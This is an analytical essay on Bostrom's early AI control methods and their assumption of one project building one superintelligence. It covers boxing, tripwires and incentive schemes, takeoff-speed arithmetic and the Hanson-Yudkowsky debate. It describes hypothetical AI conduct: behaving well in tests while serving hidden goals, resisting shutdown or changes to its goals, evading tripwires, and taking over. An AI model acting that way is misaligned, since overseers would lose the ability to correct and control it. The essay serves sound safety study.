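# The assumption of a single project and a single superintelligence in early AI control methods

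## The control problem as it was posed in 2014

The control problem is how to get a machine far more intelligent than any human to do what its makers want. Its standard early statement is in *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines a superintelligence as a system that outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Bostrom said he was not predicting a breakthrough soon. He asked what people could do beforehand to make the arrival of such a system survivable.

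In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom divided possible solutions to the control problem into two groups, limiting what the machine can do and choosing its goals. He developed them mainly for the case where one project builds one machine and gets ahead of everyone else. Much of the later debate is about how well these methods work when many organisations build many machines.

### Two agency problems

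Bostrom borrowed his framework, the principal-agent problem, from economics. The problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act on its behalf, and the two have different interests. The agent usually knows more about the job, so the principal cannot easily check the work.

Selling a house is an everyday example. In the United States, the seller's estate agent typically shares a 6% commission with the buyer's agent and with an employer, and keeps about 1.5% of the price. Suppose waiting another week would raise the offer on a $300,000 house by 3.7%, or $11,100. In *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?* (2005), a summary for the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Linda Gorman calculated that the owner would gain $10,434 and the agent $167. If another week of work costs the agent more than $167, the agent has a reason to recommend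 the lower offer.

Gorman was summarising *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed*, by the economists Levitt and Syverson (2005), which compared the homes that agents sold for clients with those they sold for themselves. In data on 98,000 sales in suburban Chicago, the agents' own homes stayed on the market about 9.5 days longer and sold for about 3.7% more than comparable houses. The price gap was larger where agents had a greater information advantage over their clients. According to the NBER summary, it was 4.3% in neighbourhoods with varied housing, where an owner has little to go by, and 2.3% where the houses are nearly alike and owners can estimate the price from past sales.

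Bostrom found two relationships of this kind in any project to build a superintelligence (pp. 127–129). One is between the sponsor and the developers. The sponsor, whose goals the machine should serve, commissions the project and could be anything from a single person to all of humanity. The developers are the scientists and programmers, any of whom might sabotage the project or bend it to other ends. Bostrom thought ordinary management could handle this risk. A sponsor can run background checks on key staff, insist on good version control and bring in several independent auditors. These measures already exist, though they cost money and slow the work down.

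In the other relationship, the project is the principal and the superintelligence is the agent, and problems arise mainly once the system is running. Bostrom thought this problem was unprecedented and needed new techniques, partly because he expected a system capable of strategic planning to behave well in tests as long as doing so served its goals.

Bostrom uses "control problem" in two slightly different senses in the book. He first uses it for the whole question of how a sponsor gets a machine that realises the sponsor's goals, and a page later only for the relationship between the project and the machine. The computer scientists Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) adopted the narrower meaning in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, but their principal is "humans" rather than the project. On Bostrom's wording, a project that gets the machine it wanted has solved its control problem,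 even if everyone else would have wanted a different one.

### Capability control and motivation selection

Bostrom divides control methods into two families: capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants to do. He illustrates both with a billionaire who endows a charitable foundation that may become more powerful than she is. She uses motivation selection when she writes the foundation's purpose into its founding documents and appoints directors who share her cause. If the foundation drifts from that purpose anyway, it still has to obey the law to avoid fines or closure, and offer decent terms to keep its staff. These outside pressures are a form of capability control.

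He described four methods of capability control, on pages 129 to 138:

- Boxing confines the system so that it can affect the outside world only through a few approved channels. The developers might put it behind a metal mesh that blocks radio signals, give it no robot arms and no internet connection, and let it answer questions only with yes or no.
- Incentive methods place the system in surroundings where serving the project is also the best way to get what it wants. The pressure may come from other powerful agents and institutions around it, or from rewards that the project hands out and can withhold.
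- Stunting holds down the system's intellect or its knowledge. Developers might run it on slow hardware with little memory, or give it no data except facts about peptide chemistry.
- Tripwires are diagnostic tests, possibly secret ones, that shut the system down when they pick up signs of danger. Some watch for attempts to break out, for instance with a fake internet port as bait, while others watch for a sudden jump in ability or a change in how the system represents its own goals.

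Bostrom gave a worked example of incentive methods on page 133. Developers build a system whose final goal is to receive secret strings of numbers that they generated before the system existed. They store the strings where they can destroy them quickly if the system tries to seize them, and they release them one by one as long as it cooperates. They also cap how much the system can gain. The first string supplies 99% of all the value it could ever obtain, the second supplies 99% of what remains, and so on. The next string is therefore always worth far more to the system than all the later ones combined.

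Let R be the value still open to the system. Suppose that cooperating carries a risk of less than 1% of losing the next string, that rebelling carries a risk of at least 2%, and that losing a string ends the supply. Cooperation is then worth more than 0.99 × 0.99R, or 0.9801R, from the next string alone. Rebellion is worth at most 0.98R, even if success would win the system every remaining string. The margin is thin on these worst-case figures, but a machine that maximises expected value would cooperate, even with no goodwill towards anyone.

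Bostrom's incentive methods included a stranger idea, which he called anthropic capture. A system might suspect that it is in a computer simulation and behave well in case whoever runs the simulation rewards good behaviour.

Motivation selection also comes in four kinds (pages 138 to 143). If it works, the machine's goals give it no reason to do harm, even when nothing prevents it from doing so.

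- Direct specification means writing down the goals or rules explicitly and building them into the system. The rules might resemble the laws of robotics that the novelist Isaac Asimov published in 1942, which begin by forbidding a robot to injure a human being, or there might be a single quantity to maximise, such as the balance of pleasure over pain in the world.
- Domesticity gives the system modest goals, so that it has no ambition to act outside a narrow field. Bostrom's example is an oracle, a machine that aims only to answer questions correctly and otherwise to affect the world as little as possible.
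- Indirect normativity leaves the values open and gives the system a procedure for working them out. One such instruction would be to achieve what people would have wished it to achieve "if we had thought about the matter long and hard".
- Augmentation starts with a mind that already has acceptable motives and makes that mind more intelligent. The obvious starting point is a human brain, either enhanced biologically or copied into software, so the method is of no use for an AI that programmers write from nothing.

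A project can combine several of the eight methods. Rewarding a machine with secret strings already mixes the families, since developers must first make the machine want the strings. The builders of an oracle can also box it so that it is unable to escape and give it domestic goals so that it would not want to. Bostrom reasoned that several independent safeguards improve the odds of success. Some methods exclude each other, though, and he advised projects to compare whole packages, each suited to a particular type of system, instead of looking for the single best method.

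### Takeoff and what might follow it

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence, by which Bostrom meant an intellect vastly greater than that of all present humanity combined. It begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has the usual information sources and technical aids. How long takeoff lasts is therefore separate from when human-level AI arrives, and a person can consistently expect a very long wait followed by a very fast takeoff.

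Bostrom defined a fast takeoff on pages 63 and 64 as one lasting minutes, hours or days, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a slow one as lasting decades or centuries. The ranges change on page 78, where a fast takeoff may last weeks and a slow one may take "many years". What people could do in the time matters more than the exact ranges. In a fast takeoff, they could rely only on preparations they had already made. In a moderate one, they could adapt existing institutions and security systems, but probably not build new ones. In a slow one, which Bostrom thought improbable, they could try different approaches in sequence, train experts and negotiate treaties.

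A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. Bostrom asked separately whether a project with such a lead would use it to suppress its competitors.

If it did, the result would be a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines such an agency as one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and can control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would all count. So would a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else, which means that a singleton could also form without anybody winning a race. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

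A multipolar outcome is a world in which several powers hold advanced AI after the takeoff and none has a decisive strategic advantage. The term describes the outcome of a race, so a race with many entrants can still produce a singleton. Bostrom also considered how a multipolar world might later merge into a singleton.

### Why control had to come first

Bostrom insisted that one or more control methods be in place before the first system became superintelligent. His argument, mainly on pages 115 to 129, starts from the possibility that the first superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage. Its goals would then determine what happens to everyone. Those goals need not be humane, because a high level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. He thought it would be technically much easier to build a superintelligence that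 cares only about calculating the digits of pi than one that cares about human welfare.

Such a machine would not leave people alone. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with very different final goals would have the same reasons to acquire resources and remove whatever might interfere, because both help with almost any goal. A machine whose final goal was to calculate pi would have reason to acquire more matter and energy for its calculations. People might try to switch it off, and their bodies contain matter it could use.

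Once a machine with the wrong goals was strong enough, it would stop its makers from replacing it or changing its preferences, since either would put its goals at risk. Projects can fail harmlessly many times, for instance by running out of money, but Bostrom pointed out on page 120 that a fatal failure can happen at most once. In the preface he wrote that it looks as if "we will only get one chance". Developers would therefore need a working control method before the first superintelligence took over.

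He made the same point in a fable at the front of the book. A flock of sparrows decides to find an owl's egg and raise the chick, so that the owl can help them build nests and watch for the cat. One of them, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should first learn to tame an owl. An elder bird replies that finding an egg will be difficult enough, and the flock flies off to look for one. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work out how to tame an owl. They have none to practise on, and they fear the others will come back with an egg before they have finished.

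## Four assumptions that can fail separately

In Bostrom's fable, one flock of sparrows looks for one owl, and none of them considers what to do if another flock finds an egg first. Similarly, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the vast majority of AI safety research has dealt with a single AI system, often with a single human implied. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes this focus as appropriate if artificial general intelligence (a system that can do any task people routinely do) first appears as an individual agent developed by one institution.

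These descriptions simplify different things: how many people a system serves, how many organisations are building one, and how many agents result. The 2014 methods also owed much of their urgency to the belief that the first superintelligent system decides everything. The single-project assumption is the whole bundle, and it contains four claims:

- One sponsor. A single party determines what the system is for, and its goals are coherent. Of any two outcomes it either prefers one or is indifferent between them, and its preferences never run in a circle. The party can be a group, provided the group has a single ranking of this kind.
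- One project far ahead. The leading project's system gains a decisive strategic advantage before any rival has a system that could stop it. Other projects may exist.
- One agent. What the project builds has one set of goals, and all its parts act on them together, however many machines or copies are involved.
- One chance. The first superintelligent system settles the outcome. If control of it fails, nobody can repair the failure later, either by correcting that system or by building a better one.

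The lead a project needs depends on the speed of takeoff. A six-month lead is huge if takeoff lasts a week and small if it lasts twenty years.

The assumptions support one another, but none of them guarantees the rest. A project years ahead of everyone might build a boxed oracle, find that its answers are unreliable, delete it and start again, so it would have more than one chance despite its lead. Bostrom allowed for some variation in a table on page 157, where he listed the need to get things right on the first try under "sovereigns", systems that pursue open-ended goals in the world on their own initiative, and added that it applies to other types "to a possibly lesser extent". Conversely, a system with strong rivals might be unable to take over the world but still able to start a war that nobody survives. There would then be only one chance, even though no project was far ahead.

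### Four cases

Suppose that one company runs a million copies of a model, all for one purpose, and that no competitor is within years of it. Whether the company has built one agent depends on the copies' goals and how well they work together. Drawing on an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman, Bostrom called groups of copied minds superorganisms if every member is fully committed to the same goal (pp. 178–179). Members would work for the common good and even accept deletion for it. On his account, they need not all descend from a single original.

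*Paths to singleton*, an essay on Benjamin Ross Hoffman's website, goes further. One of its undefended background assumptions is that agents with the same utility function will coordinate well enough to count as one agent. A utility function is a rule that scores every outcome by how much the agent wants it.

A million copies of one AI may not act as a single agent. If a program's goal is to fill its own bank account, two copies of it compete for the same money even though they run identical code. Copies that begin with the same goals may also develop different ones. Shulman imagined a police force of copied minds in which a fresh copy of the same saved state replaces each officer after a short period of work, to prevent "ideological drift" (p. 180). Copies that agree about the goal can still interfere with each other if they have seen different evidence. If conflict between the copies became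 serious enough, a multipolar outcome could begin inside a single company.

Suppose two rival companies are equally advanced and each has one unified agent. Bostrom's scheme fits each company on its own, since each has a sponsor, a project and one system to control. But a company that controls its own agent perfectly has done nothing to control its rival's. It is unclear whether anyone would get a second chance, because the well-controlled agent might contain the other one, or the other might do irreversible harm first. The existence of a rival is not enough to create this situation, because a company with a long enough lead could gain a decisive strategic advantage before the other caught up.

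An international project with many sponsors and one system raises a different difficulty. Bostrom distinguished the people who build a system from the people who decide what it is for (pp. 83–84). The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, mostly construction workers and building operators. They answered, through the army and the government, to an American electorate that made up about a tenth of the world's adults. In Bostrom's extreme case (p. 253), all of humanity, represented by the United Nations General Assembly, could sponsor a project that employs a single scientist.

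Such a project might have no competitors, build one agent and get one chance, and still have no coherent goal to give the machine. Imagine that three governments each rank three purposes for it:

| | Top choice | Middle choice | Bottom choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | Curing disease | Ending poverty | Exploring space |
| Government B | Ending poverty | Exploring space | Curing disease |
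| Government C | Exploring space | Curing disease | Ending poverty |

A and C prefer curing disease to ending poverty. A and B prefer ending poverty to exploring space. B and C prefer exploring space to curing disease. Whichever goal the machine pursues, two of the three governments would prefer a different one. An instruction to do what the majority prefers therefore doesn't determine which goal the machine should pursue, even though each government's preferences are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described cycles of this kind in 1785.

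A single project that builds a single system could also leave many powers in place. Bostrom imagined a consortium of nations that develops superintelligence jointly but gives the project no mandate to form a singleton, because the members would rather keep the world divided as it is (p. 252).

The last case is a democratic singleton. In his 2005 essay, Bostrom wrote that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain a huge variety of independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide what it does. In an endnote to *Superintelligence* (pp. 275–276), he even allowed for a singleton that only makes sure everyone respects certain international rules. Such a singleton requires neither a unified agent nor a sponsor with a consistent ranking. If it came about by treaty, it would not require a project far ahead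 of the others either.

A singleton may or may not be able to correct its mistakes. Voters can correct a mistake as long as they can still vote. The 2005 essay lists what limits the damage when an ordinary state goes bad: other states overtake it or invade it, people emigrate, foreign technology filters in, and a more successful neighbour sets an example for reformers. None of this helps if the state covers the whole world. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within itself to reduce this danger.

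*Paths to singleton* defines a singleton more narrowly, as a single superintelligent agent that controls everything. That definition excludes a world democracy, and it turns an argument that the world will end up with one decision-making body into an argument that one machine will rule it. The essay also suggests that with a singleton, giving the machine values compatible with human survival might be the only problem that matters, while a multipolar world may depend more on institutions that keep cooperation worthwhile. But a world democracy, which is a singleton in Bostrom's sense, would need good institutions too.

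### What Bostrom assumed and what he argued for

*Superintelligence* can easily seem to assume all four claims if one starts reading at chapter 9. A box on page 128 shows the control problem as "Project → System", with one party at each end of the arrow. The next page calls for a solution that works in the "very first system" to attain superintelligence. Chapter 11 covers worlds with several powers in 26 pages, but its final paragraph (p. 184) returns to how to keep "a single superintelligent AI" safely.

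On page 128, a few lines above the box, Bostrom warned that projects which believe they are in a close, winner-takes-all race may skimp on precautions against disloyal staff. So he had competitors in mind when he drew the scheme, but he treated them as a source of pressure on the project and left them out of the scheme itself.

Bostrom considered the possibility that no project gets far ahead. In Chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, he asked whether there will be one superintelligent power or many, and argued that the answer depends largely on the speed of takeoff. From this he concluded in Chapter 8 that the first superintelligence "might well get" a decisive strategic advantage (p. 115). Near the end of the book, he compared humanity to many children playing with a bomb, each with a separate trigger (p. 259). He plainly expected many developers, but argued that one of them might well prevail.

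Bostrom also said that his claim that very different machines would all seek unlimited resources is weaker if there are several winners and a machine has equals. For example, competitors might already have secured everything within reach, leaving a latecomer nothing to colonise. On page 114 he conceded that strategic considerations which "we do not currently fully understand" might be important qualifications to his examples. This concession matters more than its place at the end of a chapter suggests, because two pages later the argument that superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default uses the claim about resources.

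On pages 131 and 132, Bostrom asked whether the need to get along with others of similar strength might restrain a machine, and answered that this presupposes a balance of power. On page 158, he wrote that motivation selection is normally the only way to control a sovereign, but he made an exception for a world believed to contain other powerful superintelligences, where social pressure might also work. Chapter 11 discusses such worlds at length, partly because, as he wrote on page 159, one might come about without anybody intending it.

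Bostrom also had an argument for the claim that there is only one chance, but he stated the claim on page 129 more strongly than the argument allows. He wrote that control must be in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because nobody can add it after the system has obtained a decisive strategic advantage. Those are different moments, and a superintelligent system among equals, like many in chapter 11, may never obtain such an advantage. On page 185 he gave a better reason for acting early, which is that a superintelligent agent may be able to resist changes to its goals. That reason does not depend on world domination, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that developers may be unable to correct that system. It does not follow that everyone else has lost the chance to build a better one or to contain the bad one.

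Bostrom argued less for the assumption that the AI would be a unified agent. He wrote that an AI has an advantage over a human organisation because its modules need not have preferences of their own (p. 79), and that the fear of betrayal which holds human conspirators back would not affect an AI that "constitutes a single unified agent" (p. 89). Both statements are true of a unified agent, but neither establishes whether a project will build one. In an endnote, he admitted that the fear of betrayal may return if a group of humans controls the AI (p. 277).

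Elsewhere in the book he described great intelligence without much unity. His example on page 56 is MegaEarth, a planet with today's communication technology and a million times Earth's population. If a Newton or an Einstein is born once in every ten billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once, and the civilisation would be a loosely integrated superintelligence. In another endnote (p. 285) he compared the world economy to a weak genie, his term for a system that carries out commands. A person can pay to have a pizza delivered but can't order the economy to deliver peace, because it behaves like many genies serving different masters.

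Chapter 10 argues that software meant only as a tool may need such powerful internal search and planning that it begins to behave like an agent, even though no one intended it to (p. 158). This is a reason to expect agents, but not to expect only one.

The claim about the sponsor gets the least attention. When Bostrom set out the two agency problems, he allowed the sponsor to be anything up to humanity as a whole (p. 127), but did not ask whether humanity has goals that a machine could serve consistently. An endnote on page 282 comes close to this question. In its example, a majority of voters wants a particular kind of superintelligence and elects a candidate who promises it. The candidate may break the promise, officials may follow the letter of their instructions but not the spirit, and the scientists may have plans of their own. Finally, a technician changes "serve humanity" to "serve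 Dr. T. R. Eason". These are all failures of loyalty, and the example does not consider the voters who wanted a different machine or none. Bostrom addressed the problem of drawing one goal from many people's wishes only in chapter 13, when he discussed which values a machine should have.

The single agent and the coherent sponsor can therefore fairly be called assumptions, at least in the chapter on control methods. Bostrom argued for the claim that one project gets far ahead, and he hedged it, so that claim is more than an assumption. The single chance is an intermediate case, because he derived it from his expectation that one project would win but then, on page 129, stated it without the "might".

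He returned to the single machine on page 184 because, he said, having several powers leaves the original principal-agent problem unsolved and may bury it under new coordination failures. That is a good reason to study how to control one machine, since every developer in a crowded field still has to do it, but it does not show that controlling one machine is enough.

### Objections from the first readers

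Readers raised these issues within months of the book's publication. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, ran a weekly online reading group on the book, and her post on capability control, *Superintelligence 13* (2014), drew a comment from a participant who identified as a political scientist. The commenter noticed that many people in the discussion wrote "we", "us" and "our", and argued that politics never works that way because it always includes "them", and usually many sides with incomplete information, partly conflicting values and different operating procedures.

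The political scientist had three specific complaints. The first was that participants assumed all AI engineers would behave in similar, benign ways, although rogue states can hire talent too, and arms races turn crazy even when none of the countries involved is a rogue. The second was that even a single country has several security agencies, which keep secrets from one another and compete for authority, funding and prestige. The third was that some of these agencies would be more careful than others, even if none deliberately tried to evade the controls. The political scientist allowed that these problems didn't exactly invalidate the technical ideas, but said that people who ignored them were in danger of "spinning fairy tales".

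The remark about security agencies was aimed at the discussion, not at Bostrom's book, which says a good deal about rival states, but it does point to a gap in the book. In Bostrom's story of the voters, everyone down to the technician is supposed to serve the same principal, and the danger is that somebody will not. Background checks would not help with competing agencies, which can all be loyal to their country and still want different machines, or want the same machine under their own control.

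Another participant in *Superintelligence 13* accepted that a badly designed system would probably come first but denied that this would be the end. The participant argued that people could stop it by switching off all computers and networks for days. Companies worth trillions would go bankrupt and millions of people would die, but the survivors would then be ready to set up a global regulator. The comment gives no reason to think a superintelligent machine would let people shut everything down. But it shows that someone can expect the first system to fail without believing that there is only one chance.

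Another comment questioned the assumption of a single agent. The commenter reasoned that changing what an agent does means changing its goals, its ability to work out how to achieve them, or the circumstances in which it acts. Alternatively, the commenter wrote, someone could build a system with very good cognitive abilities that is not much like an agent. The commenter suggested that this might count as capability control, given what looked like the book's "implicit assumption that smart things are agents". The book discusses tools in chapter 10, so "implicit" is too strong, but that discussion comes after the chapter that classifies the control methods.

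Grace's own objection was that a careful project would lose its lead. She noted that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence and do not provide a way to use one to its full capacity, so "some other unconstrained AI" would overtake the controlled system as soon as somebody else was less careful. Capability control would then be much like slowing down AI research, which helps while people look for better solutions but is not itself a solution. She thought this might be too pessimistic, because a controlled system might turn out to be almost as useful as a free one that shared its makers' goals, or might at least help to bring about a more stable situation.

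If the controlled system is much less useful, though, a careful project can safely hold it back only for about as long as it stays ahead of the nearest careless one. A ten-year lead might be long enough to find a better method, but with a three-month lead the project would have to release a system it did not yet trust or let someone else release one.

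## From a head start to a single winner

A three-month lead is long enough if the leader needs only two more months to put itself beyond challenge. Bostrom argued in chapters 4 and 5 of *Superintelligence* that something like this could well happen. His argument has four steps:

- Once a system does most of the work of improving itself, its progress is likely to speed up sharply.
- Projects that race for an important technology usually finish months or years apart.
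- The leader may therefore get through the steepest part of takeoff before its nearest rival enters it, which would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.
- A superintelligent system with such an advantage would probably use it to form a singleton.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Bostrom wrote the speed of a system's improvement as a fraction (p. 75):

dI/dt = O / R

I is the system's intelligence, and dI/dt is the rate at which it rises. O is optimization power, the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it. Nobody has units for these quantities, and Bostrom called the expression "merely qualitative". It is still useful because it separates two sources of fast progress that people often confuse, a lot of effort and easy gains.

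The effort has three sources:

O = O(system) + O(project) + O(world)

The project's staff supply part of the effort to improve the system, and the rest of the world supplies part through better chips and published research. The system's own contribution starts near zero and grows with its ability. Crossover is the point at which that contribution exceeds the other two combined. From then on, every gain in ability adds substantially to the effort behind the next gain.

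Bostrom also expected recalcitrance to be low around the human level (pp. 68–73). A project could buy more computers and run more copies of its system. A single missing insight might have been holding the system back. A system with a ten-year-old's reading comprehension and a machine's speed might also master the Library of Congress in a few weeks.

Access to a library and to more computers are weaker reasons to expect a sudden gain now than they were in 2014. Developers train language models on much of the internet from the start, so a model that reaches human level will already have been trained on most of what it could read. Bostrom conceded on page 77 that nobody could cheaply scale up a system that already needed expensive supercomputers, and the leading projects now need them. That leaves better algorithms as the main source of a sudden gain.

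Feedback alone does not make a lead grow. Suppose two identical projects start some months apart, and each system does all the work of improving itself, so that O equals I. The result depends on recalcitrance:

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Growth is | The leader's relative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| rises in proportion | linear | shrinks |
| stays constant | exponential | stays the same |
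| falls in inverse proportion | faster than exponential | widens |

With constant recalcitrance k, the solution is I = Ae^(t/k), where A is the starting level. If capability doubles every 18 months, a project six months behind will always have 79% of the leader's capability. If it doubles every month, a project six months behind will have one sixty-fourth. This gap is much larger, but it is present from the start of the exponential growth, and the ratio between the two projects stays constant.

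In Bostrom's more dramatic illustration (p. 76), recalcitrance falls. Outside effort alone doubles the system's capability every 18 months until crossover, when the system begins to contribute as much as everyone else. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability has grown a thousandfold just before 18 months after crossover. At 18 months the equation gives an infinite capability, so real growth would have to fall below the curve before then.

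If a second project follows the same curve six months behind, the leader is 1.26 times as capable as the follower when the leader reaches crossover, and about 260 times as capable when it has grown a thousandfold. A project only one month behind would trail by a factor of about 40 at that later point. The case for a single winner therefore depends heavily on the shape of the recalcitrance curve, which Bostrom said was "not yet well characterized" (p. 77).

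### How long a lead has to be

For evidence on how far apart rivals usually are, Bostrom compared the dates at which the United States and the Soviet Union acquired six strategic technologies (pp. 80–81):

| Technology | First power | Approximate lag of the second, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 |
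| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 |

All six lags are longer than a takeoff of hours or days and shorter than one that lasts decades. Bostrom concluded that two projects would hardly ever go through a fast takeoff at the same time, but that several probably would in a slow one. He thought a moderate takeoff could involve either one project or several.

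Two projects can be in takeoff at the same time and still end up far apart in capability. In Bostrom's example on page 82, a project takes nine months to get from human level to crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. Its rival follows the same path six months later. The leader finishes in month 12, while the rival reaches crossover only in month 15. Bostrom thought the leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage and could disable its competitors.

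The general condition is short. Let L be the lead, a the time from human level to crossover, and b the time from crossover to strong superintelligence. The leader finishes at a + b, and the follower reaches crossover at L + a. The leader finishes before the follower's crossover only if

a + b < L + a, which means L > b.

The condition does not depend on how long a project takes to reach crossover. A project could take ten years to get from human level to crossover, and a four-month lead would still satisfy the condition if the stage after crossover took three months.

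With a two-month lead, the leader still becomes strongly superintelligent in month 12, but the follower reaches crossover in month 11 and finishes in month 14. The follower has therefore been improving itself for a month by the time the leader finishes. The example no longer establishes that there will be a single winner, though there could still be one, because even one month makes a factor-of-40 difference on Bostrom's steepest curve. The outcome depends on how steep the last stretch is and what the leader can do with two months.

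Five of the six historical lags exceed three months. If the last stretch took six months instead of three, only three of the six lags would be long enough. The lags are also between powers that finished a particular device, such as a bomb, which does not help to design the next one.

The calculation also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Bostrom knew that imitation helps followers, and compared the leader to a cyclist who rides into the wind while the others shelter behind (p. 79). He added that a rider who falls too far back loses the shelter. Similarly, a project that lags too far behind may not understand the leader's work or have the equipment to use it. In the six-month example, a rival that copied enough to cut its nine months to five would reach crossover in month 11, a month before the leader finished.

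How quickly a rival could copy the leader is debatable. Bostrom thought a rival might take many months to switch to a better approach, even if it could watch the leader closely. In Grace's reading group discussion of Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another answered years later that the rival might be slow to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might depend on the leader's computers. Neither obstacle seems likely to delay a government for long, but even a few weeks would matter in a three-month race.

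The argument also jumps from finishing first to being able to dominate. A strongly superintelligent system in a data centre does not yet own factories or an army. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a member of the team behind a well-known forecast of rapid AI progress, discusses how long industry would take to convert. It cites the Willow Run plant in the Second World War, which was producing a bomber an hour three years after the American government asked Ford for the plant. The forecasters thought superintelligence might manage a similar conversion in one year, though the post's writer was sceptical of their argument. Even one year is four times the margin in Bostrom's example, so the leader would have to hold back its rivals by faster means, such as hacking their computers. The post predicts that hacking will be among the first AI abilities to matter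 geopolitically.

### One project or a whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson had objected to this picture since 2008, when he debated it with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts, together with a live debate from 2011. "Foom" is their word for an AI's sudden rise to overwhelming power. Both men expected machines to become more capable than people, but they disagreed about whether the growth would happen inside one project or across an economy whose members trade with and copy each other.

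Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He said the real person who had come closest to trying this was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

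Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed what was new. Engelbart's tools did not change the human brain, which still did the designing. An AI that understood its own design could improve itself, then use its improved abilities to make further improvements. He thought the nearest precedents were the origin of life and the rise of human intelligence, and did not put farming or industry in the same category.

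Yudkowsky also argued that the gains would stay within one project. AI projects in 2008 had incompatible designs and hardly ever used each other's results. Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time. Even if they run the same code, each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further thoughts on it, so neither can simply copy the other's thoughts. Copying is much harder if their designs differ. He thought that by the time AIs could trade improvements, they would be able to do AI research themselves, and one of them would probably have taken off already.

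In the 2011 debate, Hanson answered from economic history by contrasting three big accelerations in growth. The first humans displaced their competitors almost completely, since the groups had little way to share what they knew. Farming spread about half through farmers taking over land and half through neighbours copying them. The regions that industrialised first gained an advantage, but they needed one another's goods and others could imitate them. Hanson attributed the trend mainly to information leaking more easily, and he expected it to continue. Even so, he gave Yudkowsky's scenario a small chance and was glad somebody was working on it.

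Hanson returned to the subject when Bostrom's book came out in 2014. He thought intelligence was a name for being good at many mental tasks using many good mental modules, so there was no single place to improve it. He thought expecting a lone superintelligence project was the same sort of mistake that someone in the year 1000 might make on hearing that "industry" was coming and involved iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry and carries it into the town square to make everyone bow down. Hanson asked how one small project could innovate faster than everyone else combined, when the others were also trying and could use similar feedback. A project that kept its work secret would also give up the money it could earn by selling that work.

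In terms of Bostrom's equation, Hanson's objection is that O(world) will also grow while O(system) grows, because the rest of the world is automating too and sells its improvements to everyone. The system may then never do most of its own improving. Grace made the related observation that if most of a system's improvement before crossover comes from the rest of the world, then the rest of the world is presumably improving about as fast during that period.

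A small model shows how much sharing matters. Suppose one system is twice as capable as another, both grow exponentially by their own efforts, and a tenth of the work that each does also improves the other:

dI₁/dt = I₁ + 0.1 I₂ and dI₂/dt = I₂ + 0.1 I₁.

In each unit of time, a system working alone would grow 2.7-fold. After ten units, both systems are tens of thousands of times more capable, and the leader's advantage has fallen from 100% to about 9%. With no sharing, it would still be 100%. Falling recalcitrance could outweigh this effect, but a modest leak is enough to close the gap when growth is only exponential.

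Hanson's objection is strongest against a small project and a very short takeoff. In 2008 he took Yudkowsky to mean growth of about twenty orders of magnitude in roughly a week. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't sound right. He expected some years of work before a critical point, and wrote that a two-year takeoff would still support his argument. Hanson said that if the AI were visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of". By then they were arguing about security as much as about growth. Bostrom's own example takes a full year, so the objection that weeks are too short doesn't apply to it either.

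The project's size also matters. In a reply that Grace published alongside her summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. By his estimate, even this would give it only a modest share of world output, and a thousandfold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A participant objected that a project doesn't need half the economy, because it could target the armed forces or steal what others produce. Christiano thought governments would be more likely to seize a rich company's assets than the company would be to get away with robbing them.

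If we apply his arithmetic to a bigger project, one that spends $100 billion, it needs a hundredfold rise to reach the same total. As AI companies grow, they need a smaller jump to outweigh everyone else, though they also become harder to hide.

Both men's pictures of AI have proved partly wrong. Hanson admired Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts one by one, and expected progress to come from accumulating a great deal of content. Deep learning instead produced a wide range of skills from one general method, given enough data and computing power. In a discussion of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate, one commenter remembered Hanson's model as implying that deep learning couldn't possibly work, since each skill would need its own engineering. But the barrier to sharing that Yudkowsky described has largely gone. Developers build on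 similar published designs, their models can exchange information in plain English, and a company can train its own model on the answers of a rival's model.

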